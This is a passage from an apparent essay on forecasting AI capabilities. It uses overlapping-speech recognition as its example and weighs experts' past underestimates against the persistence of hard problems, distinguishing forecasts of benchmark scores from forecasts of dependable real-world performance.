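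That last result comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while each of the previous leaders had solved one. But the errors in the tournament were in the same direction. If general models keep improving at many tasks together, a specialist who extends the trend of today's overlapping-speech systems could make the same error that someone extrapolating from ImageNet scores would have made in 2011.

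However, the weaknesses that remain in 2026 have survived the advances that removed the others, and overlapping speech has outlasted several generations of recognisers. Average ratios from tasks that machines have mastered may therefore be too low for overlapping speech. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also found in spring 2026 that experts had, within nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact, so moving their new dates earlier by the size of their old errors could correct the same mistake twice.

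For forecasts of a score on a published test, the repeated underestimates seem to be the stronger evidence, so it is reasonable to put somewhat more than half the probability before the experts' median date. They are much weaker evidence about dependable performance in any room, because hardly any of them came from tests of that kind. For that forecast, the experts' date can stay in the middle, with a wide range on both sides. In the example, a system has a better than even chance of passing the test by late 2031. If the specialists also give five years for dependable performance, there is only an even chance of reaching it by then.
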